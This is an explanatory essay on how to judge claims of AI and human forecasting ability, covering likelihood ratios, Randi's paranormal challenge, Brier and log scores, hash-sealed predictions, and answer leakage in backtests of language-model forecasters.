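# Proving what an AI can do: exams and forecasting records as evidence

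## What an impressive result has to rule out

A demonstration of ability is a feat performed or reported as evidence of what a person or machine can do. People have long asked psychics, dowsers and stock pickers for such demonstrations, and they now ask AI systems for them too. The makers of these systems point to long forecasting records, perfect scores on new exams and solutions to open mathematical problems. The claimant is the person, company or AI system whose ability is in question. The examiner is anyone independent of the claimant who sets, holds or grades the test, though many feats have no examiner. How much a feat proves depends on its rival explanations, which are the other ways it could have come about.

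Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in 2026 the founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The post's author believed him, having expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters at about that time. A reader without that expectation has to consider what else could have produced the same gain.

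- Luck. The claimant guessed and the guesses came out right. At fair prices a bettor with no edge expects to end with the $35 he started with, whatever his strategy, so his chance of ending with $2 million can be at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000.
- Leakage. The answers reached the claimant before or during the test. Leakage hardly arises for bets on events still to come, but it is the main worry with examinations, because the questions may already sit in a model's training data.
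- Inside information. The claimant knew something true that other people had no way of knowing, say from a friend in the office that takes the decision.
- Copying. Somebody else did the forecasting, and the claimant took over the number from a market price, a crowd average or a better forecaster.
- Hidden human help. A person chose the bets, or corrected the machine's worst ones, and the company credits the machine.
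- Selection among many attempts. If 57,000 people each stake $35 at fair prices, luck alone may carry one of them to $2 million, and that is the one whom bloggers hear about. A company that runs fifty bots and shows the accounts of the best one does the same thing on a smaller scale.

The simplest check would be to ask the claimant to repeat the feat. Astral Codex Ten asked whether the founder could multiply his money a second time. He said no, because Kalshi offers only so much easy money, his AI had already taken it, and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. That is a reasonable answer if his AI is skilled, but he could give the same answer if it had only been lucky.

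### How far a success should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feat supports the claim that an AI has an ability. It is the probability of the feat if the AI has the ability, divided by the probability of the feat if it does not. A ratio of 1 means that the feat is no evidence either way. The odds that the AI has the ability after a success are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio.

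Suppose that 1% of claimants have the ability they claim, and that an able claimant passes the test 80% of the time. A claimant without the ability passes by luck 0.1% of the time and because of leaked answers 2% of the time. If 100,000 claimants take the test, 800 of the 1,000 able ones pass. Of the other 99,000, 99 pass by luck and 1,980 because of leaked answers. Only 800 of the 2,879 passes are by able claimants, so a pass should raise belief in the ability from 1% to about 28%.

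An examiner disappointed by 28% can make the questions harder, so that nobody gets through by guessing, or guard the answers better.

| Test | Passes by luck | Passes by leakage | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100 | 38 | 28% |
| Harder questions | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 100 | 40 | 29% |
| Better-guarded answers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 80% |

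Making a lucky pass a thousand times rarer raises the probability that the AI has the ability by only one percentage point. As long as answers leak 2 times in 100, the likelihood ratio can't rise above 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, however hard the questions are. The most probable rival explanation limits how strong the evidence can be, and in a well-designed test that explanation is seldom luck.

Selective reporting also weakens a result, because it makes a lucky pass more likely. If a claimant makes *k* attempts, each with chance *p* of passing by luck, and reports only a success, the chance of having at least one lucky pass to report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, twenty attempts raise that chance to almost 2 in 100, which is as damaging as the leak.

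The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a real case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory. In a long telepathy experiment, Mrs Stewart guessed right 25.4% of the time, where chance predicts 20%. Over so many trials, luck is extremely unlikely to produce such a surplus. Before concluding anything, Jaynes advised asking whether the data are also extremely improbable if she does have telepathic powers, since only the comparison between hypotheses matters. He then added deception and error as possible explanations. A more sensational result makes chance less plausible, but it doesn't favor telepathy over deception, because both would explain the surplus. A reader who initially thought deception more likely than telepathy therefore becomes surer of deception.

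Around 1980, two teenage conjurors secretly working with Randi, the magician whose prize is discussed below, posed as psychics at a university laboratory and outperformed all its other subjects. Their results fell sharply when the head of the laboratory tightened the controls. More trials under the old controls would have strengthened the evidence against chance without ruling out trickery.

The calculation's weakness is its inputs. An examiner can usually compute the chance of passing by luck, but he has to estimate the chance of a leak, and the 1% prior is an opinion. Someone who started at 10% would be at 81% after the original test, while the sceptic, who started at 1%, would be at 28%, and the test could not settle their disagreement. If the answers were well guarded, they would end at 98% and 80%. Better security therefore raises both estimates and brings them closer together, which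 matters because a demonstration is usually meant to persuade people who are not already persuaded.

### Agreeing beforehand on what counts as success

These probabilities mean nothing until someone has defined a pass. Tests of psychics are an instructive example. In 1964, the stage magician James Randi offered $1,000 of his own money to anyone who could prove a paranormal power. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge*, a critical history, a donor raised the prize to $1 million in 1996, and Randi's foundation kept the offer open until 2015. The foundation counted more than 1,000 applicants, none of whom won.

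The James Randi Educational Foundation's *Application for Status of Claimant* (2011) sets out the protocol. Its first rule, which the foundation called the most important, required the applicant and the foundation to agree in advance on the power to be shown, the limits of time and place, and "what will constitute both a positive and a negative result". After that, any change to the procedure required a new agreement signed by all parties. The applicant might first give a non-binding demonstration under similar conditions, so that both sides could see whether the test was fair. The applicant then took a preliminary test and, if they passed, a formal test for the prize money.

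Some of the minor rules directly address rival explanations. The foundation accepted only a performance within the agreed limits, not anecdotes or records of earlier events, so applicants could not rely on remembering their successes and forgetting their failures. Applicants who failed had to wait a year to reapply and could apply no more than twice, which reduced the chance of passing by luck after repeated attempts.

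The test of Patricia Putt on 6 May 2009 shows the purpose of the first rule. Putt said she could describe strangers by psychic means, and two British psychology professors, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French, ran her preliminary test. She wrote readings for ten volunteers, who wore gowns and masks and were not to interact with her, so that she could not use their looks or reactions. Each volunteer then read all ten descriptions and chose the one that fitted her best. Putt and the foundation had agreed that five correct choices would be a pass, and she had signed a statement that the protocol was a fair test of her ability.

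No volunteer chose her own reading. Skepticblog's *Putt's mulligan* (2009) recounts that Putt seemed at first to accept the result but later announced that she had scored ten out of ten, because every volunteer had found a reading that she thought fitted. The rules required every volunteer to pick one. By Putt's definition, a person with no powers scores ten out of ten every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her perfect score is no evidence that she has any. She also complained that the volunteers' costumes had made her work harder, even though she was claiming a perfect score. Without the signed figure of five, the dispute would have come down to her word against the professors'.

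If the readings are no better than random, each volunteer has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing her own. The binomial formula then gives a probability of 0.0016, or about 1 in 610, of reaching the agreed bar of five or more matches in ten. Daily Grail's *Randi's Million Dollar Challenge Fail*, by the critic who also wrote the encyclopedia's history, gives the same figure of over 600 to 1. Putt's score of zero matches happens by chance 35% of the time, so it isn't evidence of anything. A psychic whose readings the right volunteers recognise 80% of the time would pass this test 99 times in 100, while one with a real but faint gift, whose readings they recognise 30% of the time, would fail it 85 times in 100.

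The long quarrel over the challenge's odds is about that difference. The application form contains no odds, and in practice they varied. Psi Encyclopedia puts the usual odds of passing by chance at about 1 in 1,000 for the preliminary test and 1 in a million for the formal one, so someone without powers would pass both about once in a billion tries. In 2008 Randi announced a reduction to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The encyclopedia gives the combined odds as a million to one, but the correct figure is ten million to one. The reduction doesn't seem to have taken hold, since the preliminary test at the foundation's 2013 conference had odds of 1 in 1,140. For a television programme in 2011 the foundation dropped the preliminary stage, and the parapsychologist Dean Radin calculated that one of the tests required odds of 29.6 million to 1.

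Critics object that a psychic who beat odds of 800,000 to 1 in the formal test would fail, although any fair judge would find that result remarkable. Steven Novella, a fellow of the foundation who had run three of its preliminary tests, replied in NESS's *Defending the Million Dollar Challenge* (2013) that a threshold of 1 in 20, common in published science, would give a million dollars to every twentieth applicant. Over a thousand attempts, chance alone would be expected to cost the foundation about $50 million in prizes at a threshold of 1 in 20, $10 million at 1 in 100, and $1,000 at one in a million. Novella also conceded that the challenge was a public demonstration, built to test people who advertise dramatic powers, and that it could not detect faint ones.

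Both sides have a point. The extreme odds protected the prize money but added little as evidence. As the table above shows, once luck is a less likely explanation than trickery, making it even less likely hardly matters. The masks, the blind choice among ten readings and the signed definition of success made the test informative, and they would have worked just as well without a prize.

The challenge also had a fault that an examiner of AI systems could easily repeat. The foundation approved each protocol and stood to lose a million dollars if the claimant passed, so claimants had some reason to doubt its neutrality, and several well-known parapsychologists said openly that they did not trust Randi. Failures can have other explanations too. Daily Grail raised the possibility that sceptical volunteers had deliberately avoided choosing their own readings. This is far-fetched in Putt's case,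 since a volunteer can avoid her own reading only if she recognises it. But it would have made a real psychic fail, and asking the volunteers a few questions beforehand could have guarded against it.

### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasts are harder to mark than the readings Putt's volunteers chose, which were either right or wrong. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. An impressive result requires many forecasts and a rule for combining them.

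Most people judge a forecaster by the share of questions they got right, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes. That share is nearly useless by itself because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, "85% right" depends entirely on how hard the questions were. A perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. Serious questions can also be easy, since many ask whether something dramatic will happen by the end of the month, and usually it doesn't. If 90 in 100 such questions resolve to no, someone who answers no to all of them without reading them is 90% right, which beats a forecaster who scores 85% on the same set.

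Counting hits also discards the forecast probabilities, which the Brier score includes. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. On the scale in the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, a forecaster who gave 100% to the right outcome scores 0, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity.

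Take three questions, of which only the first resolves to yes, and three forecasters.

| | Question 1 (yes) | Question 2 (no) | Question 3 (no) | Brier score | Mean log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 90% | 70% | 20% | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| Bold | 99% | 95% | 5% | 0.30 | −1.02 |
| Shrugging | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Careful's squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18; the natural logarithms of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 average −0.51. Careful and Bold each got two questions out of three right, so a count of hits can't separate them, but both scores can. Bold gained a little on the questions he got right, but lost so much by giving 95% on the one he got wrong that he finished behind someone who answered 50% to everything.

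Squared error and the log score diverge when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.1%. Their squared errors are 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the log score because it distinguishes such forecasts, and Metaculus wants good forecasts of rare and consequential events. The drawback for an examiner is that one confident mistake can ruin a long record.

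Brier scores from different places may not be on the same scale. The version for questions with several possible outcomes sums the squared errors over all the outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, this gives exactly twice the figure above, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation for the scoringrules software package. Careful's 0.18 becomes 0.36 for the same forecasts.

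Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability he believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If he believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, his expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't control the second term. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than his true belief makes his expected score worse. If he believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

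Some scoring rules reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Suppose the penalty is the plain difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that difference. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.42 if he says 70%, but only 0.30 if he says 100%. Forecasters in a contest scored this way would claim to be certain of everything, and their stated probabilities would not show how confident they really are. Even a proper rule, which gives honest forecasts the best expected score, can fail if the organisers award prizes badly. When only first place wins a prize, a middling forecaster may do better to gamble on extreme numbers, since a bad score leaves him no worse off than a mediocre one.

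A good Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. Suppose 50 of 100 questions resolve to yes. Ann says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another, and she scores 0.25. Ben says 90% on fifty questions, of which 45 resolve to yes, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he scores 0.09. Carl sorts the questions as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. He is miscalibrated, because a tenth of his forecasts are wrong despite his certainty, but he still scores 0.10, far better than Ann's 0.25.

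The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions (0.25 here), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.01 for Carl and nothing for the others), minus a credit for sorting (0.16 for Ben and Carl and nothing for Ann). A claim of calibration alone therefore doesn't distinguish a forecaster from Ann, who is calibrated but earns no credit for sorting. Calibration is also the easiest part to fake. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes how a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass a calibration test by choosing forecasts strategically.

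Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score alone, like a percentage alone, means little to an outsider. On questions where the answer is no nine times in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% gets 0.09, the same as Ben, just by knowing the base rate. The post *Scoring Rules* lists the drawback of average Brier scores as the possibility that other people forecast easier questions. A common fix is to compare each forecaster with the community's average score, but the post says forecasters can then gain by answering only the questions on which they think they know more than the rest.

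Metaculus addresses this problem with the peer score, which compares a forecaster's accuracy with that of others on the same question and is positive for those who were more accurate. In its simplest form, it is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so the effect of difficulty cancels out. In the table above, Careful scores +0.35, Bold −0.42 and Shrugging +0.07. Metaculus also averages over the time that a question is open, to reward people who update their forecasts when news arrives.

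Shrugging knew nothing, but his score of +0.07 was above zero because Bold was in the pool. How much a peer score tells us depends on who the peers were, so a company that reports one for its AI system also has to identify them. Astral Codex Ten concludes that forecasters can only be ranked against one another. It adds that such a ranking has an absolute meaning when it includes people whose ability outsiders already have a sense of, such as ordinary members of the public, intelligence analysts, or superforecasters, who were selected for their top records in earlier tournaments.

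## Showing that the forecast came before the outcome

A Brier score or a peer score means something only if the forecaster gave the probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes. The easiest way to prove this is to publish each forecast immediately, on a dated page that the forecaster cannot edit. But a published forecast can change the event it is about, and rivals can copy it. To avoid this, a forecaster can seal the prediction and reveal it later. A company with a new model may not want to wait a year for questions to resolve, so it will usually run a backtest, in which the model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known.

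### Sealing a forecast

Suppose an AI gives an 83% chance that a merger between two companies will fall through by 30 June. Its developer fears that publishing the forecast would move the share prices and perhaps stop the merger. The developer can instead publish a hash commitment, a code computed from the forecast's text that commits the developer to that text without revealing it.

1. He writes the forecast out in full, with the event, the deadline, the probability, his name and the source that will settle the question.
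2. He adds a long random string at the end.
3. He runs the whole text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and publishes the result.
4. After 30 June he publishes the text and the random string.
5. Anyone who doubts him runs the same function on the text and the string, and checks that the 64 characters match.

The SHA-256 function is public and quick to run, but nobody knows how to recover a text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but adding a line break after the word gives a hash that begins 5891b5b5. The claimant therefore has to keep the exact file, because a stray space would change the hash and make an honest forecast look forged.

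The random string makes guessing the forecast impractical. An outsider can't reverse the hash, but he can hash possible sentences and see whether one matches. If he knows that the forecast is about the merger and that the probability is a whole percentage, he has only 101 numbers to try. If the sentence could be worded in ten thousand ways, there are about a million candidates, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds. A random 128-bit string multiplies the number of candidates by about 3 × 10^38.

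James Randi's foundation once published a commitment that outsiders could decode. For a "remote viewing" challenge, it locked an object in a box in its Florida office and put out a short code of digits that described the object. *James Randi owes me a million dollars* recounts how Matt Blaze, who wrote it, and Jutta Degener recognised the first ten digits as the ISBN of a college dictionary. They found a copy in a library and turned to page 275, where the fourteenth entry from the bottom was "compact disc", the object in the box. The foundation also had not fully specified how to read the code, so Blaze could make it point to the Communist Manifesto by taking the 14 as "first column, fourth entry". The foundation could have used that freedom to deny a real psychic the prize. A commitment has to hide the text from other people and also keep the person who made it from changing its meaning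 later.

Whether a published hash binds a forecaster to one prediction depends on the hash function. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to find the winner, and they gave a hash as proof. Further down the page, they revealed that they had used MD5, an older function for which cryptographers had learned to make collisions, meaning different texts with the same hash. By chaining eleven collisions, they had prepared twelve PDF files with the same hash, each predicting a different winner, so that they could produce the right one after the election. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one PC.

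A collision needs a stretch of random-looking data, which researchers have hidden in invisible images inside PDFs. A short plain-text sentence has no room for such data, but the random string hashed with it has some. A careful claimant therefore states the string's length in advance and uses a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a collision.

A hash also doesn't show when it was made. On 28 January 2011, a LessWrong forum user called Quirinus_Quirrell posted the hash of a prediction under the title *A sealed prediction*. He wrote that he was not ready to raise the subject, but wanted to be able to show later that the prediction had not been obvious only in hindsight. Readers pointed out that he could edit the post to change the hash. LessWrong marked edited comments with an asterisk, but not edited posts. Several readers copied the hash into their own comments. Another wondered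 whether Quirrell owned all of those accounts, and suggested that everyone keep a private copy.

They were improvising a trusted timestamp, which is a record kept by someone the claimant does not control, showing that the hash existed on a certain day. A newspaper notice would work, as would a copy in the Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages. A timestamp proves only that the hash existed by that date, and the Internet Archive saved Quirrell's page in early 2012. If his prediction was about an event in 2011, the archived copy can't show that the prediction came first, and a sceptic would have to rely on LessWrong's own dates and the readers' comments.

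Quirrell had used the hash function SHA-1, and one reader warned that cryptographers would probably break it soon. They produced a collision in 2017. Quirrell responded to the warning by posting hashes of the same text under three other functions, so that a forger would need two texts that had matching hashes under all four.

Blaze doubted that such schemes suit public demonstrations, because it is hard to explain to a non-specialist what a matching hash proves. He considered instead a sealed box in a prominent public place, opened at an advertised ceremony, but conceded that a magician like Randi would know simple ways to rig it.

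### Opening only the hits

Nearly eight years after Quirrell's post, a reader noted that Quirrell had still not revealed the text. The reader had seen many hashed predictions but had never seen anyone reveal the text of one. He wrote that if somebody now revealed a correct prediction, he would be about as impressed as he would be by a lottery winner, given all the losing tickets.

A claimant can fake a perfect record on ten yes-or-no questions by writing out all 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, sealing each one with its own hash, and later opening only the set that turns out right. Computing the hashes takes a fraction of a second. If the questions are coin flips, a claimant who seals one set has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record. Sealing 100 different sets raises the chance to about 1 in 10, and sealing all 1,024 makes it certain. Whenever the claimant succeeds, the public sees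 only the one perfect set. If the claimant could have sealed every set, a perfect record is equally likely with or without forecasting skill, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it isn't evidence of skill.

A strong hash function does not prevent this. Stevens and his colleagues needed a broken one only to put twelve predictions under one hash. They could just as easily have posted twelve SHA-256 hashes, each under a different name, and revealed only the correct prediction.

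Announcing in advance when a hashed forecast will be revealed helps a little. In *Raymond makes a psychic prediction for 2006*, a post on Microsoft's developer blogs, Raymond gave the hash of a forecast and said he would publish the forecast itself at the end of the year. His readers knew when to ask for it, but they had no way to tell whether he had posted other hashes elsewhere.

A pseudonymous programmer, George, built on Quirrell's post by making a website that publishes sealed predictions automatically. The user enters a claim, a public teaser and an opening date. The site generates a random string, displays the hash and stores the claim in encrypted form. On the chosen date it publishes the claim and the random string, so anyone can recompute the hash. George does not let users edit or delete sealed claims, to stop them from sealing many similar claims and deleting the wrong ones.

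This site reveals a user's wrong claims along with the correct ones, although someone with ten accounts could still draw attention only to the best one. George admits that he could decrypt claims early, so users have to trust him not to. They also have to trust him for the dates, unless someone outside the site has copied the hash. He plans to base each user's track record partly on other users' votes on the opened claims, which is no substitute for a proper scoring rule.

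To prevent a claimant from revealing only his good forecasts, an examiner can require him to reveal his forecast for every question on a fixed public list. The examiner publishes the questions, say forty of them, before anyone forecasts, with a date for revealing each forecast. The claimant submits one hash per question under his own name, and the examiner accepts no second set. Any forecast he fails to reveal gets the worst possible Brier score, which is 1. Suppose he reveals thirty forecasts with an average score of 0.10 and says he has lost the other ten. His score is then (30 × 0.10 + 10 × 1) / 40 = 0.325, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% to every question.

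Each forecast on the list needs its own random string. If the claimant used the same string for all of them, he would reveal it when he opened the first forecast, and outsiders could then work out each remaining probability by trying all 101 possible values. The list also prevents him from choosing his questions after seeing the answers. The examiner still has to allow for luck, because a hundred other people may have handed in forecasts too.

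### How answers get into a backtest

With a sealed list, the claimant still has to wait for the outcomes. A backtest can be scored the same day because it uses events that have already happened. The tester picks a past date, tries to give the model only the information available then, and asks about events between that date and the present. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the model can still get information about the outcomes.

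A language model asked to forecast past events may have read the outcomes during training. Its maker states a cutoff date for the training text to warn users that later information may be missing, but doesn't certify that the model has seen nothing newer. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Biden had met Xi that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November, though the meeting wasn't officially announced until 8 November, after the stated cutoff. They concede that this isn't proof, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

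A model can also learn facts from after its training cutoff when a company trains it further on users' preferences, or through the instructions the company places before every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude, whose cutoff was November 2024, reportedly mentioned Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The release date is a safer limit. If a company releases a model in March and leaves it unchanged, the model can't have learned April's news.

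Search is harder to control. Most forecasting systems look for news on the web, and testers have relied on the search engine's date filter to keep later pages out. But publishers update articles without changing the date, and old pages carry new sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. They gave only a handful of examples, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues later audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo and found both unreliable for backtests (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026).

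Even correctly dated pages can reveal the outcome, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A model that sees such results can infer that something happened there.

Some testers run a second filter over the search results to discard articles that mention later events, but it misses some. The filter can also make the test too easy, because it removes articles that argued for the wrong outcome and were later updated with the right one. Those articles would have misled a forecaster at the time. A cleaner solution is to search pages saved at the time, using a search method that has not been updated since, though the results will often be poorer.

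In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the leak through training data "parametric leakage" and the leak through the supplied information "feature leakage". The choice of questions can also reveal answers, even if no later text reaches the model. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester could use that question in 2025 only because she had died, which settled the answer as no. If she had still been alive, the answer would have been unknown, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, and the tester would have had to leave the question out. A model that knows the test is in 2025 can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

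Paleka and colleagues found that the answers could be inferred this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. If a forecaster who would otherwise have a Brier score of 0.20 could infer the answers to a tenth of the questions with certainty, the score would fall to 0.18. That improvement is larger than the lead behind either of the claims discussed below. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers. This removes many questions with distant deadlines.

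Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions right by using such clues.

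### Correcting a leaky score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older questions, the tester suspects that it memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied this check to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still failed. A model's training data is more informative about the weeks after its cutoff than about the following year, so even without leakage its scores decline over time, as they would if it had memorised the earlier answers.

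Passing the check is no more informative. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester who has only the forecasts and outcomes cannot determine how much leakage has improved a score. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1. Adding questions doesn't narrow this range, so the tester needs information from outside the backtest.

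If a model's cutoff is known accurately, a sudden rise in error at that date measures the leakage there, because forecasting skill should change gradually while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A tester can also compare the model with a clean one that cannot have seen the answer to any of the questions. Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones, where lower is better, while the clean model scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same questions. The clean model got worse by 0.03 and the tested model by 0.06, so Zhang and Stadie's method attributes the extra 0.03 to leakage and corrects the tested model's earlier score from 0.12 to 0.15. This assumes that both models would have worsened equally without leakage. A clean model that is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge worsens less than it should, which makes the leakage look larger than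 it is.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's error. Zhang and Stadie treat leakage as moving the forecast from the value it would have had without leakage towards the true outcome. If leakage moves the forecast by a fraction *w* of that distance, the squared error shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of what it would have been. Suppose a model without leakage would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the error to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction a complete memory would bring. The benefit is largest on questions with surprising outcomes, where a forecaster can also most easily stand out from the crowd.

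Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on pairs of twin models, planting leaked answers in one twin. The methods detected the planted leaks and found none in the clean twin. On leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check. Zhang and Stadie conclude that backtests are worth keeping if the tester has one sound reference. However, a finding of no leakage is weaker evidence than it seems, because news often reveals an outcome before the official resolution date, which makes the jump that the tester is looking for less distinct.

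*Reading or Remembering* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured memory directly by giving models only a date and asking whether American economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. For comparison, it also tested models trained only on text from before a fixed date. Pure guessing would rank a strong quarter above a weak one 50% of the time. Some models that could not have known most of the answers did so up to 64% of the time, just by associating certain dates and eras with growth. A tester who used 50% as the baseline would have mistaken this for memory.

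Six of seven modern models did better than the main memory-free comparison, so they probably remembered something. It is less clear how much such memories improve a forecast. When the researchers used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to forecast growth, any advantage from memory was only a few percent, too small to distinguish from noise in their data.

The tester has to keep the answers away from the model, because telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, found a 52% gap between models that pretended not to know the answers and models that really didn't know them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus, describes this as a gap in Brier scores. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite work in which models recalled economic figures despite instructions to respect a historical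 cutoff.

### Two claims to match human forecasters

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the bot, which used GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against an event, weigh them and give a probability. The researchers tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had already been resolved. To keep the outcomes from the bot, they relied on GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and restricted the news search by date. The bot was 87.7% accurate, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate. The bot's Brier score was 0.0934, against the crowd's 0.0952.

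An average lead of 0.0018 per question over 177 questions adds up to 0.32 in squared error, which a single leaked answer could account for. If the bot would have given 57% to an event that did not happen, and a leaked article moved its forecast to 0%, that one question would have produced the whole lead.

The bot's lead also depended on Platt scaling, an adjustment that passes all the bot's forecasts through a fitted curve to correct habitual over- or underconfidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the bot's score before scaling as 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's. Platt scaling is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but Phan and colleagues did not apply it to the crowd. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still have won if they had. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting itself and declares the conflict of interest.

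Critics also looked for leaks of later information. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, a commenter tried one of the Center's own examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. He searched Google for pages from before October 2023, and the first result, dated August 2022, contained updates from 19 April 2024.

Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, then ran the Center's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023.

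| Test | Questions | Bot's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center's backtest | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |
| The same without Platt scaling | 177 | 0.0999 | 0.0952 |
| Halawi's rerun | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 |

The crowd also did worse on Halawi's questions, so they were harder, and scores are only comparable within each row. In his rerun, the bot trailed the crowd by 0.054, and its lead over someone who answers 50% to everything was only slightly larger. Halawi also reported that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson's election as Speaker of the House, which happened at the end of October 2023 and was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

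One of the bot's makers replied that they had screened out leaked articles more strictly than the critics assumed. Some evidence supports this. The LessWrong commenter found that the code did check when a page was last updated, though he doubted that the check was reliable, and Paleka and colleagues confirm that the team filtered out articles with obvious later information. Phan and colleagues had also limited their claim from the start. By "superhuman" they meant roughly as accurate as a crowd, which they considered better than almost any individual, and they acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions about to resolve.

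Halawi's rerun was also a backtest, and one commenter found the result so bad that he wanted someone else to check it before he trusted it. If Halawi's result is right, leaky searches probably don't fully explain the Center's result, because Halawi used the same search code and leaks should have helped the bot on his questions too. The difference would be better explained if the model had learned answers in training, or if the Center's set of 177 questions was favourable. To settle the matter, Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in a contest on unresolved questions and offered to pay for running it.

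The second claim came with more safeguards. AIA Forecaster searches the news repeatedly, combines the forecasts of several runs, then applies Platt scaling. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it scored 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its makers acknowledged the risk of leakage and found that it affected 1.65% of search results.

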